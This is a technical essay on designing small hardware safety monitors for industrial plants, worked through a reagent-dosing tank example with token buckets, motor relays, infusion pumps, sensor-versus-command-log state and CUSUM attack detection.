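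The bound can fail if the circuit rounds the refill rate up or lets the pump run without enough tokens. If the monitor counts hundredths of a millilitre and refills once a second, 400 mL an hour comes to 11.1 units per second. Rounding down to 11 keeps the hourly maximum at 596 mL, while rounding up to 12 raises it to 632 mL. The monitor must also check for enough tokens before it lets the pump run, as the textbook's definition requires. At full speed the pump delivers 2.5 mL in a second. If the monitor let it run whenever the bucket wasn't empty, and stopped subtracting at zero, each second's refill of 0.11 mL would allow another 2.5 mL and the pump would never have to stop.

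Motor relays use the same arithmetic, but their total drains over time. ABB's *REM610 Motor Protection Relay* manual describes a relay that adds the duration of each motor start to a register and blocks further starts while the register is above a limit. For a motor whose maker allows three 60-second starts in four hours, ABB recommends a limit of 121 seconds and a drain of 15 seconds an hour. Three starts in a row take the register to about 180 seconds, and a fourth can begin 3 hours and 56 minutes after the first. This is four minutes before the four-hour window ends because the limit includes a one-second margin, which probably keeps a slightly slow start from blocking the third. But from then on, the relay allows only one start every four hours, a third of the rate the maker allows.

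### Why one limit isn't enough

A bucket that works for one period may allow far too much over another, which is also why the LHC uses 12 windows. The tank's bucket would allow 9,800 mL in a day. If the plant has a daily limit of 4,000 mL, the designer can add a second bucket that holds 1,600 mL and refills at 100 mL an hour. On its own, the second bucket would allow 1,700 mL in an hour, so the monitor needs both buckets and must subtract every dose from each. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, similarly describes network traffic with two rates and two buckets (ITU, 2010).

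Hospitals combine a timer with a cumulative limit in patient-controlled analgesia, where an infusion pump gives a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. U.S. Pharmacist's *Pearls and Pitfalls of Patient-Controlled Analgesia* lists the usual settings, which include a lockout interval between doses and a limit on the total over one or four hours. Pharmacy Times' *Patient-Controlled Analgesia* gives the example of 2 mg of morphine per press, a ten-minute lockout and a continuous 1 mg an hour, for a maximum of 13 mg an hour. Those settings would still allow 52 mg in four hours. A four-hour limit can cap that, but without the lockout a patient could use up the allowance in a few minutes.

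Even well-chosen limits cover only what the monitor counts. A flow meter that rounds each second's reading down to the nearest 0.01 mL misses a trickle just under 0.01 mL a second, which adds up to almost 36 mL an hour, or 864 mL a day. To prevent this, the designer can round up every flow above zero or carry the remainder from one reading to the next.

Short events can escape a cumulative limit in the same way if a device checks each one separately. Schneider Electric's *Thermal Memory* explains that some circuit breakers don't trip during repeated motor starts because each overload is too short, even though the heat builds up. A breaker with thermal memory adds up the heating from every overload, however short. But some small amounts are harmless. The protection described in ABB's *Motor Protection with ATEX-Certification* (2005) doesn't respond to uneven loading of a motor's three phases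 below a set level, normally 10% of rated current, because such loading doesn't overheat the motor. A designer can use such a threshold only if the plant could run just below it indefinitely.

A cumulative limit can also be exceeded when each source has its own total. Arcjet's *Rate Limiting Algorithms* describes limiters that count by identity, such as a network address or a user account, so someone with ten accounts has ten allowances. Similarly, if two pumps feed the tank and each has its own 600 mL limit, 1,200 mL can enter. The monitor should keep one total for the tank, using a meter on the shared inlet or a sum over all the pumps.

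A limit on the total within a window can miss harm that lasts longer than the window. A cold tank that receives 600 mL every hour never breaks Rule C, but it holds 3,000 mL of unreacted reagent by the fifth hour. Motor relays deal with this by letting the total fall only as fast as the motor recovers. *Motor Thermal Capacity Used* (2018) describes a heat register that the relay updates from its previous value on every cycle of the power supply. In ABB's 2005 manual, the estimate falls three to five times more slowly when the motor has stopped, because a stationary motor cools more slowly. The estimate in Rule D is the equivalent for reagent. A simpler alternative is a batch total, which returns to zero only after the tank has drained.

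### Loss of power

Any monitor that keeps its total in ordinary memory, such as a safety PLC, loses that total in a power cut. Anyone who can interrupt the power can therefore gain another 600 mL each time.

Motor relays have the same weakness, in some cases by default. According to Siemens' *7SK80* manual, engineers can choose whether the relay resets the calculated motor temperature to zero when the supply fails or keeps it in non-volatile memory. The factory setting is to reset it. For motors in places with explosive gas, Siemens' *Zusätzliche Informationen zum Schutz von explosionssicheren Motoren* (2022) requires the setting that keeps the value, which preserves it for at least 321 minutes. It also warns that a power failure during a restart lockout cancels the lockout, unless the failure is short enough for the relay to keep running.

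A stored total is out of date by the time the power returns. The relay in ABB's 2005 manual saves the clock time along with the temperature, and works out how far the motor has cooled from

new temperature = ambient + (old temperature − ambient) × e^(−outage / cooling constant)

In ABB's example, a motor at 141 °C in 40 °C surroundings cools to 96 °C during a ten-minute outage. The calculation assumes the motor was off throughout, and the result depends heavily on the cooling constant. The example uses 1,026 seconds, but a few pages earlier the manual gives 3,336 seconds for the motor it is describing, which would leave the motor at 124 °C after the outage.

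When the relay has no reliable total, it has to start from an assumed one. The 2005 manual recommends starting from a motor's full working temperature after a long outage, whose length the relay's clock may not measure accurately. The REM610 always starts at about 70% of the motor's thermal capacity. This is above its default restart limit, so the motor has to wait, but an engineer can raise the limit to 80%, which could let the motor start at once. An operator can also reset the thermal level from the front panel while the relay is powering up.

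A token bucket monitor can make the cautious assumption by always starting with an empty bucket. A power cut can then only reduce the allowance, so the bound of B + rT holds through any number of interruptions without non-volatile memory. Dosing can resume slowly at once, and the bucket is full after half an hour. The seven-total design would have to start as if 600 mL had just gone in, which would block all dosing for at least an hour.

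Operators of a plant with frequent power cuts may want a retained total anyway. The monitor should then record each dose before it lets the pump run, because a cut between pumping and recording would leave that dose out of the total. It must also be able to detect a half-written value, for example by keeping a second copy, and should assume the worst case if the copies differ.

### Acknowledgements and emergency overrides

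An operator normally presses a button to acknowledge an alarm. If the same button clears the total, the full limit becomes available again after every alarm. *Chapter 6* of one motor relay manual describes a relay that separates the two functions. A lockout reset leaves the heat register unchanged, so a motor that restarts too early may trip again quickly, while an emergency restart sets the register to zero.

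Emergency restarts exist for plants where stopping the process would be worse than losing the motor. According to the *339 Motor Protection System* manual, closing the emergency contact clears the heat register, the count of starts per hour and the timer between starts, and disables all of the relay's protection while the contact stays closed. Engineers can also assign the function to a virtual or remote input, so a controller that can drive that input can remove every limit.

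Other relays can keep or restore more of the thermal level. The REM610 lowers it just enough to allow at least one start. The relay in GE's *P24DM* manual lowers its thermal memory only to 90%, though it lifts all the other restrictions on starting. The relay in *Setup and Use* sets its memory to zero, but if engineers have connected temperature sensors to the thermal calculation, the memory returns to the level indicated by the hottest sensor once the contact opens. An override for Rule C could work like the REM610's and allow one extra dose of, say, 50 mL, which the monitor would still add to the total.

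Who can reset a total matters as much as what the reset does. *Protection Elements*, from another relay manual, allows an early lockout reset only with a higher-level login. The *CADD-Solis VIP Ambulatory Infusion Pump Clinician Guide* describes three levels of code, and only the administrator's can restore factory settings. The REM610 doesn't require a password until its owner has replaced the default. It also accepts changes to its thermal level over a serial link. It records each change as an event, which helps an investigator but doesn't stop the motor from starting. For a sign-off layer, a key switch wired directly to the monitor is better, because the controller can't turn it.

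Routine record-keeping can also require resets. The University of Toledo's *Patient Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Guidelines* instruct nurses to clear the pump at the end of every 12-hour shift and before moving a patient, so that they can record how much drug it has given. Clearing the total is sensible for record-keeping, but if a pump used the same total to enforce its limit, each change of shift would restore the full allowance. A monitor should keep the total it uses to enforce the limit separate from the one that people read and clear.

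### New batches and changes of mode

Clearing the total is sometimes correct, such as when a pump moves to a new patient, but someone could also clear it while the pump is still treating the old one. Sims Deltec's *CADD Prizm PCS II 6101 Yellow Ambulatory Infusion Pump* (2022) warns that the "New Patient Marker" option clears the lockout and the delivery limit, so the patient could receive a dose as soon as the pump starts. The pump in *Getting Started*, from a different manual, prompts staff at every switch-on to say whether the patient is new, which gives them a chance to answer wrongly each time. For the tank, the monitor should accept the equivalent "new batch" command only after a level sensor shows that the tank is empty.

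Changing settings can unintentionally clear totals. According to Siemens' 2022 supplement, the relay's thermal memory returns to zero when someone blocks or switches off the overload protection, reconfigures it, or changes any setting that affects the calculation. A controller that could briefly switch Rule C off during a cleaning mode would get a fresh allowance when it switched the rule back on. The monitor should keep counting in every mode, even when it isn't enforcing the limit.

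Motor drives offer a function, safely limited increment (SLI), that restarts its limit by design. Pilz's *Safely Limited Increment (SLI)* defines it as the distance a motor may travel after a start command. In Kollmorgen's *SLI (Safely Limited Increment)*, the function measures that distance from the motor's position at activation. In SEW-Eurodrive's *Functional description*, the drive recalculates the limits from the actual position at each new enable signal. With a 10 mm increment, a machine can therefore move half a metre over 50 enable signals without a violation.

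This is reasonable if a worker presses a button for each step and can see where the machine is going. If the controller supplies the enable signal, the function limits only the size of each step. Pilz notes that a sensor that measures relative movement is enough, but it doesn't measure how close the machine is to a wall. To limit overall travel, the designer needs a fixed end position or a running total of distance that a new enable signal doesn't reset.

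### Clocks, overflow and replacement

A monitor that calculates elapsed time from the time of day is vulnerable to anyone who can set the clock. In antirez's example of a token bucket, the program calling the limiter supplies the current time, and the code refills the bucket based on the time elapsed. That may be acceptable when a company's own servers make the call. But if a plant's controller supplied the time, it could send a time half an hour ahead and fill the tank's bucket at once.

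ABB warns that the REM610's clock can also jump by accident, forward or back by a second or a minute, if synchronisation messages arrive at the wrong time. In the ten-minute outage from ABB's 2005 manual, if the clock came back an hour fast, the calculated motor temperature would be 42 °C instead of 96 °C.

The remedy is a monotonic clock, a counter that only goes forwards. The monitor's own oscillator drives it, and it has no input for setting it. The monitor can still log the time of day. If the oscillator stops, a monitor that samples the flow on each tick will stop counting reagent, so a separate watchdog circuit should cut power to the pump when the ticks stop.

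A total can wrap round at its maximum or at zero. A total that counts up should stay at its maximum, like Rule B's timer, and keep the pump blocked. A bucket must stop refilling at its capacity and never go below zero. In a 15-bit register that counts hundredths of a millilitre, subtracting 2.5 mL from a remaining 1 mL wraps round to about 326 mL, more than the bucket is meant to hold. Checking first that the bucket holds the full amount prevents this as long as the pump can't exceed its rated speed. Extra bits for a negative balance would cover a pump that does, and make it wait until refilling had brought the balance back to zero.

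Replacing the monitor is also a reset, since the new device has no record of what the old one allowed. ABB's 2005 manual tells engineers to assume a warm motor when they first commission a relay, and a replacement for the tank's monitor should likewise start with an empty bucket. Maintenance staff have to keep the pump disconnected while no monitor is in place. Starting with an empty bucket works because Rule C covers only the past hour. If a limit covers a machine's whole life, such as the number of times a breaker may open before it is overhauled, waiting can't replace a lost total. The total has to stay with the machine, for example in a memory chip fixed to its frame, and a new monitor that can't read it should keep the machine off until an inspector has set a value.

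## Should the monitor rely on its own sensors or on the command log?

To apply Rule C, the mixing tank's monitor must track how much reagent has entered the tank during the last hour. It can calculate this from the pump commands it has allowed or read a flow meter. The same choice arises for everything else in the monitor's *world state*, its stored description of the physical plant.

*Command-log reconstruction* means inferring the world state from the commands the controller has sent. It needs no new sensors, and it lets the monitor check a command before it takes effect. If the log shows 595 mL and the controller sends a command for 10 mL more, the monitor can block the command before any of that 10 mL reaches the tank. *Independent sensing* means measuring the world state with sensors that the controller cannot read from, alter or share. It shows what actually happened, but usually only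 afterwards.

### How the command log drifts

A total reconstructed from the command log is right only if the starting figure was right, every actuator carried out its commands exactly, and nothing else affected the plant. Suppose the controller runs the tank's pump at 10 mL a minute, but the pump delivers 3% more. A technician also flushes the pipe by opening a valve that bypasses the pump, and reagent flows through it at 20 mL a minute for six minutes. The reconstructed total would omit both the pump's extra 3% and the 120 mL that came through the valve.

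| Source of reagent | Amount in the command log | Amount in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Pump, running for 60 minutes | 600 mL | 618 mL |
| Valve opened by hand for 6 minutes | 0 mL | 120 mL |
| Total for the hour | 600 mL | 738 mL |

A slightly lower limit is enough to allow for the pump's error. The error never exceeds 3% of the total in the window, because each dose's error drops out when the dose expires. Limiting the logged total to 582 mL therefore keeps the true total under 600 mL. If the monitor instead kept a running total of all the reagent ever pumped, that total would be 432 mL too low after a day of continuous pumping, and the error would keep growing.

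No margin can account for the valve, because nobody knows in advance how long it will stay open. The designer could lock it shut or fit a switch that shows whether it is open. The switch adds one input to the monitor, which can then assume the maximum possible flow whenever the valve isn't closed.

An actuator can also fail to follow commands. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues made an acid pump at a room-sized research water treatment plant keep running after "off" commands and report that it had stopped. A command log would have shown no acid going in while the water became steadily more acidic.

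This is less of a problem for a sign-off layer whose contact carries the pump's electric current, because opening the contact stops the pump regardless of what the pump reports. The layer still depends on the contact, which can weld shut.

### What a sensor can miss

A flow meter on the tank's inlet would measure both the pump's extra 3% and the reagent from the bypass, if it sits downstream of where the two pipes join. But if the meter reads 3% low, the monitor would allow almost 619 mL an hour, slightly more than the inaccurate pump delivered.

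Many sensors also register the effect of a command late. In the water plant, the controller switches the acid pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95, yet the pH swings well past both limits. Urbina and colleagues estimated that the water responds about 35 time steps after the pump starts and 20 after it stops. A monitor that relied on the pH alone would detect an overdose only after most of the acid had gone in.

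The industrial security podcast Unsolicited Response lists five points where a false reading can enter: the sensor, its link to the PLC, the PLC, the link from there to the operators' computers, and the software on those computers. A monitor that takes its readings from the operators' network is exposed to false readings from the first four.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed the PLCs controlling uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and sabotaged the centrifuges by changing their speed. During the attack, it replayed readings recorded during normal operation, so the operators saw nothing wrong. A monitor that received its readings through the same PLCs would have received the recording too, but a speed sensor wired only to the monitor would have measured the real speed.

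### Where the monitor connects

The monitor's position determines which commands and readings it receives.

| Position | What the monitor receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' network | Requests to the PLCs, and their replies | Commands that a corrupted PLC program issues by itself; false replies |
| PLC's output | Every command from that PLC | Changes to the command on its way to the actuator; commands from other controllers |
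| Actuator's terminals | The power or signal that actually arrives | Broken shafts, leaks and valves opened by hand |
| The process, through the monitor's own sensor | The physical result | Anything too recent or too small to measure |

At the water plant, Urbina and colleagues inserted a device into the few metres of cable between the PLC and its pump and sensor. They could do this because the network there didn't authenticate messages. A monitor at the PLC's output would have recorded a correct "off" command even if the device had sent the pump a different one.

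#### On the network

The easiest place to add a monitor is the network, where it can listen without touching the equipment. *Through the Eye of the PLC* (Hadziosmanovic, Sommer and colleagues, 2014) describes a detector that extracts the values of PLC variables from network messages, learns how each one normally behaves, and flags departures. They report that it reliably detects direct attacks on process control, based on traffic from two working water plants that serve about a million people. They claim only to have explored its potential for detecting attacks that falsify the measurements.

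*Distributed Intrusion Detection System for SCADA Protocols* (Nai Fovino, Masera and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that checks for dangerous states instead of departures from normal behaviour. (SCADA systems are the networks and software that operators use to supervise a plant.) The program keeps a virtual image of every programmable logic controller (PLC), updates it from passing messages, and compares it with a list of critical states. In the paper's example, two valves regulate a steam pipe. The commands to open the first valve and close the second are each permitted, but the pipe may burst after both are carried out.

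The rules combine present values with AND, OR and NOT, so they need no memory beyond the image. This works when the danger depends only on the plant's present arrangement, however it came about, but the language cannot express a delay such as Rule B's.

The rule that Nai Fovino and colleagues print for the steam pipe seems to have its comparisons reversed. It flags the first valve when it is less than half open and the second when it is more than half open, which is the opposite of the danger they describe. Testing whether the program follows the rule would not reveal this error, so somebody has to check the rule against the pipe.

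Their prototype was fast enough for a plant. On a testbed modelled on a gas power station, it updated 2,000 one-bit values in 0.06 milliseconds and checked 2,000 two-condition rules in about 10 milliseconds. The prototype only raised alerts, but *Critical State-Based Filtering System for Securing SCADA Network Protocols* uses the same idea in a filter. A related design from Nai Fovino, Carcano and colleagues also predicts when the plant is approaching a critical state.

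A full image of a PLC's registers would be too large for a simple hardware monitor, so a designer would store only what the rules use. Urbina and colleagues recorded traffic at a large American water facility where most PLCs had 200 to 600 registers. At 16 bits per register, one PLC's image would take 3,200 to 9,600 bits. The steam pipe needs only two bits, one for whether the first valve is more than half open and one for whether the second is less than half open.

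The image also drifts, because sensor readings change without any command. Nai Fovino and colleagues correct this by regularly querying the PLCs. This works only if the PLCs reply accurately, so a corrupted PLC could keep the image wrong indefinitely.

#### At the controller's output

McLaughlin's *Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* (2013) describes C2, which checks commands on their way from the controller to the machinery. C2 compares each command with a safety policy based on the device's mechanical limits and on what nearby devices are doing. McLaughlin tested it on six representative control systems and reports an overhead below 3.5%. He also reports that refusing a command never caused new unsafe behaviour, which matters because operators sometimes send legitimate but slightly wrong commands.

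In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) observe that the evidence for C2 and a similar design came from simulation, and they aim for proofs instead. They give each PLC a separate monitor that has no internet or USB connection and whose rules cannot be changed while it runs. To test the design, they simulated a water plant, ran the PLC programs on Raspberry Pi computers, put the monitors on FPGAs, and infected the PLCs with five kinds of malware.

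In this arrangement, the sensor readings also pass through the monitor on their way to the PLC and the operators, so a corrupted PLC can't send the operators recorded readings, as Stuxnet did. But Lanotte and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the sensors or their signals, so the guarantee doesn't cover tampering before the readings reach the monitor.

#### At the operator's desk or inside the PLC

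An operator's request can be dangerous even if every PLC works properly. CPAC, a program designed for power grids (Etigowni, Tian and colleagues, 2016), predicts the effect of each request before allowing it. In the paper's example, an operator asks to raise the output of a generator in Boston. CPAC calculates that this would push a New York transmission line to 110 kV, above its 100 kV limit, and refuses the request.

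Etigowni and colleagues ran CPAC on a model of the Polish grid with more than 2,700 buses, the junctions where lines meet. Each check took less than 150 milliseconds, and they report that CPAC would have detected and mitigated three past blackouts. However, CPAC relies on the whole energy management system being uncompromised, including the software that estimates the grid's condition from sensor readings. It protects against a careless or malicious operator at a terminal, but an intruder who corrupted those estimates could make a dangerous request look safe.

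*Detecting Safety and Security Faults in PLC Systems with Data Provenance* (Al Farooq, Marquard and colleagues, 2019) describes PLC-PROV, which records a PLC's sensor and actuator values with their times. It links these values in a graph so that an administrator can trace a command back to the readings that caused it.

Al Farooq and colleagues give the example of a building that unlocks its secure area when a smoke detector sounds. An intruder in the public part of the building forges the alarm, and the doors open. The better clue to the forgery is the signal's source, because a real alarm from the secure area arrives on its own input line, while the forged one comes from elsewhere on the network. A missing rise in temperature might also expose the forgery, but a careful intruder would fake the temperature reading too. The paper describes how PLC-PROV would alert staff to the forged alarm,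 but gives no detection rates.

A full graph grows for as long as the plant runs, so a small device couldn't store it. But a monitor with its own wire to each detector can distinguish detector readings from network messages without the graph, because network messages can't arrive on those wires.

### Deviations too small to raise an alarm

A monitor that has both commands and sensor readings can check them against each other. It predicts the next reading from the commands, then calculates the *residual*, which is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual readings. The simplest test is stateless, meaning it raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. Urbina and colleagues found that the vast majority of the earlier research they surveyed used stateless tests.

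They compared these with a test called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which stores a running score:

new score = max(0, old score + residual − allowance)

The allowance is slightly larger than the average residual in normal running, so the CUSUM score usually stays near zero. A lasting disagreement makes the score climb. When it passes a threshold, the test raises an alarm and resets the score to zero. When the acid pump falsely reported that it was off, only the CUSUM test detected the false report.

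Suppose the tank's monitor compares the commanded and metered flow once a minute, and the true excess is 0.9 mL each time. A stateless test with a threshold of 1 mL would never raise an alarm, although an extra 54 mL would enter the tank every hour. With an allowance of 0.3 mL and a threshold of 3 mL, the CUSUM score would rise by 0.6 mL a minute and trigger the alarm in the sixth minute, after an excess of 5.4 mL.

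An attacker who knows the settings can still stay below them. The total deviation that the test lets through in T minutes is

deviation ≤ threshold + allowance × T

which has the same form as the limit for a token bucket. In the tank it comes to 3 + 0.3 × 60 = 21 mL an hour. The allowance can't be much smaller, because the pump's ordinary 3% error already takes up 0.3 mL a minute.

Urbina and colleagues gave their attacker this advantage, with full knowledge of the model, the test and the thresholds. In one experiment, the attacker falsified a tank's level readings so that they rose more slowly than the water. The inlet should have closed at 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m. Against the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused constant false alarms. The CUSUM test prevented a spill while raising a false alarm about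 every 170 minutes.

Urbina and colleagues consider that rate, which amounts to eight alarms a day, tolerable. It may be for an operator who can glance at a screen, but an owner would soon disconnect a sign-off layer that stopped the pump at every alarm.

The quality of the prediction also mattered, although no model stopped the attack permanently. With the most elaborate model of the water's chemistry, the attacker needed more than five minutes to bring the water below pH 5, the level that damages the plant, compared with less than three minutes for two simpler models.

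The strongest evidence for using commands and readings together comes from a power grid simulation in which the attacker controlled an actuator but not the sensors. Urbina and colleagues compared a model that predicts the next reading only from earlier readings with one that also uses the commands. Including the commands made the frequency change that the attacker could cause undetected an order of magnitude smaller.

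All such tests fail if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. The false readings can then match the commands exactly, and the residual stays at zero while the plant does something else. One possible remedy is to identify each sensor by its noise, the small random errors that differ from one sensor to another. A study listed by CPS-VO, an online research community for cyber-physical systems, did this with over 90% accuracy at two water testbeds and also detected attacks designed to evade statistical tests. A replayed recording would contain the real sensor's noise, though, so the method may work better against invented readings than against replayed ones like Stuxnet's.

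### Combining the two

*Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, 2020) applies the combined approach to a whole plant. Its system, SCADMAN, merges the programs of all the PLCs into one, runs it alongside a model of the physical process, and checks whether the reported commands and readings are consistent with both. In the paper's example, one PLC opens valves to fill cans with paint and another weighs the cans. If the first opens a valve without reporting it, the weights reported by the second show that the cans are filling too fast.

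SCADMAN detected every attack that Adepu and colleagues tried on a real water treatment testbed, with no false alarms at its normal thresholds. They assume the attacker controls only one or a few PLCs and that reports reach SCADMAN unaltered. SCADMAN is also a large program that has to change whenever a PLC's program changes, so it suits a control room better than a small sign-off device.

The tank needs much less. Each minute, the monitor can add the larger of the commanded and metered amounts to Rule C's total. The metered amount is larger if the pump delivers too much or somebody opens the bypass, and the commanded amount is larger if the meter sticks or reads low. The total is too low only when both amounts are wrong in the same minute. Comparing them every second would catch faults sooner, but random meter errors would push the total up because the monitor would keep choosing the higher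 value.

A CUSUM test on the same two amounts shows when one source has become unreliable, so staff can repair it before the other fails too. The monitor must store the alarm in a separate bit because the score returns to zero. Its response at the pump until the repair should depend on whether stopping the pump is safe.

The extra memory is modest, at 44 bits on top of the 80 that Rule C already uses. At a resolution of a hundredth of a millilitre and the pump's full speed of 150 mL a minute, each of the two one-minute amounts takes 14 bits. The minute timer takes six, the score nine and the alarm one. A slow sensor needs more memory, because the monitor has to keep each prediction until the matching reading arrives. For the acid pump's 35-step delay, the monitor has to store the last 35 on-or-off commands, which takes 35 more bits.

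#### Resynchronising

After a restart, the monitor can immediately restore part of the world state by reading the tank's temperature and level and whether the stirrer is turning. It can't tell from its sensors when the reagent was added, because a full tank looks the same whether the last dose arrived five minutes ago or yesterday. It therefore still has to start from the worst case for Rule C.

Corrections during normal running carry a different risk. If every prediction starts from the latest reading, a false reading that drifts gradually from the true value shifts the prediction too, so the residual stays small. A prediction that ignores the readings avoids this problem, but its own errors build up, like the pump's 432 mL a day.

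For a safety limit, a sensor reading that makes the situation look worse can correct the stored total at once, because a mistake would only cause a needless stop. A reading that makes it look better should change nothing until a second sensor or a person at the tank confirms it. Otherwise, anyone who could falsify one reading could erase the stored total.

### Which quantities need their own sensor?

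Every dedicated sensor needs calibration, cabling and protection from tampering, and an outsider has to inspect all of it. A sensor is easiest to justify where something other than a monitored command can change the quantity it measures, or where errors in the log accumulate. The hand valve can change reagent flow without a monitored command, so the meter on the shared inlet should be the first purchase.

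The stirrer also qualifies, because its motor can run while a broken coupling leaves the blades still. Neither the command log nor a current sensor on the motor would necessarily reveal this, but a rotation sensor on the shaft below the coupling would detect it. That sensor would also replace Rule A's stored bit, leaving less state in the device to verify.

The case for giving the monitor its own sensor is weaker for the heater, provided the heater's current flows through the monitor's own contact. The monitor then controls the power directly and needs only a feedback signal to confirm that the contact has opened.

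Rule D's estimate of the unreacted reagent depends on flow and temperature, so those two sensors deserve more care than Rules A to C alone would justify.

A thermometer in the liquid would help Rule B as well, because scalding depends directly on temperature. It would detect if the reaction had kept the tank hot after 300 seconds. However, if the thermometer stuck at a low reading, the drain could open while the liquid was still scalding. Keeping the nine-bit timer and requiring both a low reading and an expired timer would prevent this for the first five minutes, when the liquid is likely to be hottest.

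## How much of a physical model can the monitor carry?

To enforce Rule D, the mixing tank's monitor has to estimate how much reagent is still unreacted. Given trustworthy readings of flow and temperature, it can do so with a model of the reaction:

dm/dt = feed − k × m

Here m is the unreacted reagent in millilitres, "feed" is the flow in millilitres per minute, and k is the fraction that reacts per minute. This kind of reaction, called first-order, slows down as the reagent runs out, so a dose doesn't quite finish in the ten minutes the earlier example assumed. But with k at 0.1 per minute, steady pumping still leaves 100 mL unreacted. The limit is still 300 mL, because that much reagent reacts at 30 mL per minute, the fastest rate the cooling can handle.

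### One register for the reagent

If the monitor updates its estimate once a minute, the equation becomes

new m = factor × old m + dose

The circuit needs one register, one multiplication and one addition. It multiplies m by the share of the reagent left after a minute. That share is e^−0.1, or about 0.905, in a warm tank and 1 in a cold one, because the example treats the cold reaction rate as zero. Rounding 0.905 up to 29/32 removes the need for a multiplier, because the circuit can shift the binary digits of m to get m/16 and m/32, then subtract both from m.

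Suppose the controller has pumped 290 mL into a cold tank and keeps requesting 10 mL a minute, and the tank is warm from the 32nd minute on.

| Minute | Tank | Estimate if the pump runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Cold | 290 + 10 = 300 mL | Allowed |
| 31 | Cold | 300 + 10 = 310 mL | Refused, so the estimate stays at 300 mL |
| 32 | Warm | 29/32 × 300 + 10 = 281.9 mL | Allowed |
| 33 | Warm | 29/32 × 281.9 + 10 = 265.4 mL | Allowed |

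The estimate fits in a 16-bit register when stored in hundredths of a millilitre. The monitor already has a minute timer and a one-minute flow total, so Rule D adds little more than this register.

The value of k is harder to get right than the circuit. Suppose a contaminant halves the true k to 0.05, and the controller pumps 20 mL a minute for half an hour, which uses up Rule C's allowance. The monitor's estimate ends at 202 mL, but the tank holds 311 mL. If somebody forgot the catalyst the reaction needs, the tank would hold all 600 mL, and the estimate would still be 202 mL.

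A designer who is unsure of k needs the lowest plausible value for the estimate and the highest for the limit. A low k raises the estimate, while a high k lowers the limit because reagent that reacts faster gives off its heat faster. The cooling can handle 30/k millilitres, which is 300 mL at a k of 0.1 but only 150 mL if the tank overheats and k doubles. If k lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the estimate for steady pumping rises to 125 mL and the limit falls to 250 mL, which still leaves room for normal running.

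Rounding also causes errors. Hardware usually uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit. Shorter time steps can make the rounding error worse, even though they look more accurate. If the monitor updates once a second instead of once a minute, only one part in 600 reacts at each step. With eight binary digits for the factor, the designer has to choose between 256/256, at which nothing ever reacts, and 255/256, which corresponds to a k of 0.23 per minute. Sixteen digits reduce the error in k to about 0.2%.

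The estimate itself is also rounded by a fraction of a unit at each update. If the once-a-second circuit always rounds down, it loses up to 0.01 mL a second, but each error shrinks along with the reagent, so the estimate is never more than 6 mL too low. If the circuit rounds up, the estimate is never too low, but it stops falling at just under 6 mL even after all the reagent has reacted. Both errors are small compared with a limit of 300 mL.

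### The same equation in motor relays

Motor protection relays have run this kind of model for decades, with heat in place of reagent:

τ × dθ/dt = (I / I_max)² − θ

Here θ is the stored heat as a fraction of the level at which the relay stops the motor, I is the current, I_max is the highest current the motor can carry indefinitely, and τ is a time constant. The current is squared because heating in a wire grows with the square of the current. Squaring it takes the relay one more multiplication per tick.

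Suppose a motor with a time constant of 20 minutes carries 1.5 times I_max. It reaches the limit in 11.8 minutes if it starts cold, but in 2.8 minutes if it has been running for a long time at 90% of I_max.

The model assumes that the whole motor is at one temperature and that ventilation is steady. A winding heats faster than the iron around it, so a designer may add a second register with a shorter time constant. If dust blocks the air vents, the motor gets hotter at the same current and the estimate is too low, an error that only a temperature probe would reveal.

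### Tables of safe states

Rule D may need more than one limit. The safe amount of reagent depends on the temperature, and on how full the tank is, because a larger volume of liquid absorbs more heat. The designer can work out in advance which combinations are safe and store one bit for each in a table. At six bits (64 levels) per quantity, the three quantities need 2^18 entries, or 32 KiB. The monitor then needs only one memory read per decision, however complicated the physics used to compute the table.

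Each added quantity makes the table 64 times larger, but the equations that update the estimates grow much more slowly. In a linear model, where each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones, n quantities need n registers and at most n² multiplications per tick.

| Quantities | Table of safe states | Multiplications per tick to update a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 bits | 1 |
| 2 | 512 bytes | 4 |
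| 3 | 32 KiB | 9 |
| 4 | 2 MiB | 16 |
| 6 | 2^36 bits, or 8 GiB | 36 |

An inexpensive FPGA can easily handle six quantities if the model is linear. *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (Mlynář, Berndorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller and a Kalman filter implemented on a low-cost board. A Kalman filter predicts the next state from a model and then corrects the prediction with a measurement. This one handles up to three coupled oscillators, each with a position and a velocity. An 8 GiB table, by contrast, would need memory outside the chip.

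To fill the table, the designer uses *reachable sets*, the conditions that a plant can get into from a given start. Here, the designer works backwards from the unsafe region. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the states from which the worst disturbance can force the system into the unsafe region within a set time, whatever the controls do. On a grid, the designer first marks the unsafe cells, then marks every cell from which each available command could lead to a marked cell under the worst disturbance, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. A monitor that can only stop the pump has just one available command, so it has to refuse earlier than a monitor that could also increase the cooling.

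Storing the table in read-only memory adds no state bits, but someone has to check its 262,144 entries or the program that produced them. The table is also correct only for the plant the designer modelled. Weekly and Bayen argue that a table computed offline becomes outdated when the obstacles, disturbances or dynamics change, and they recompute theirs continually. Their program solves a four-dimensional problem with about 920,000 grid points in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor.

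Bui, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems With An FPGA*, had already done this five times a second for a four-dimensional model of a car, up to 16 times faster than an optimised program on an ordinary processor. The grid takes up tens of megabytes, more than the chip can hold, so the FPGA streams it from external memory through four computing units. Each unit needs nine neighbouring points to update one value.

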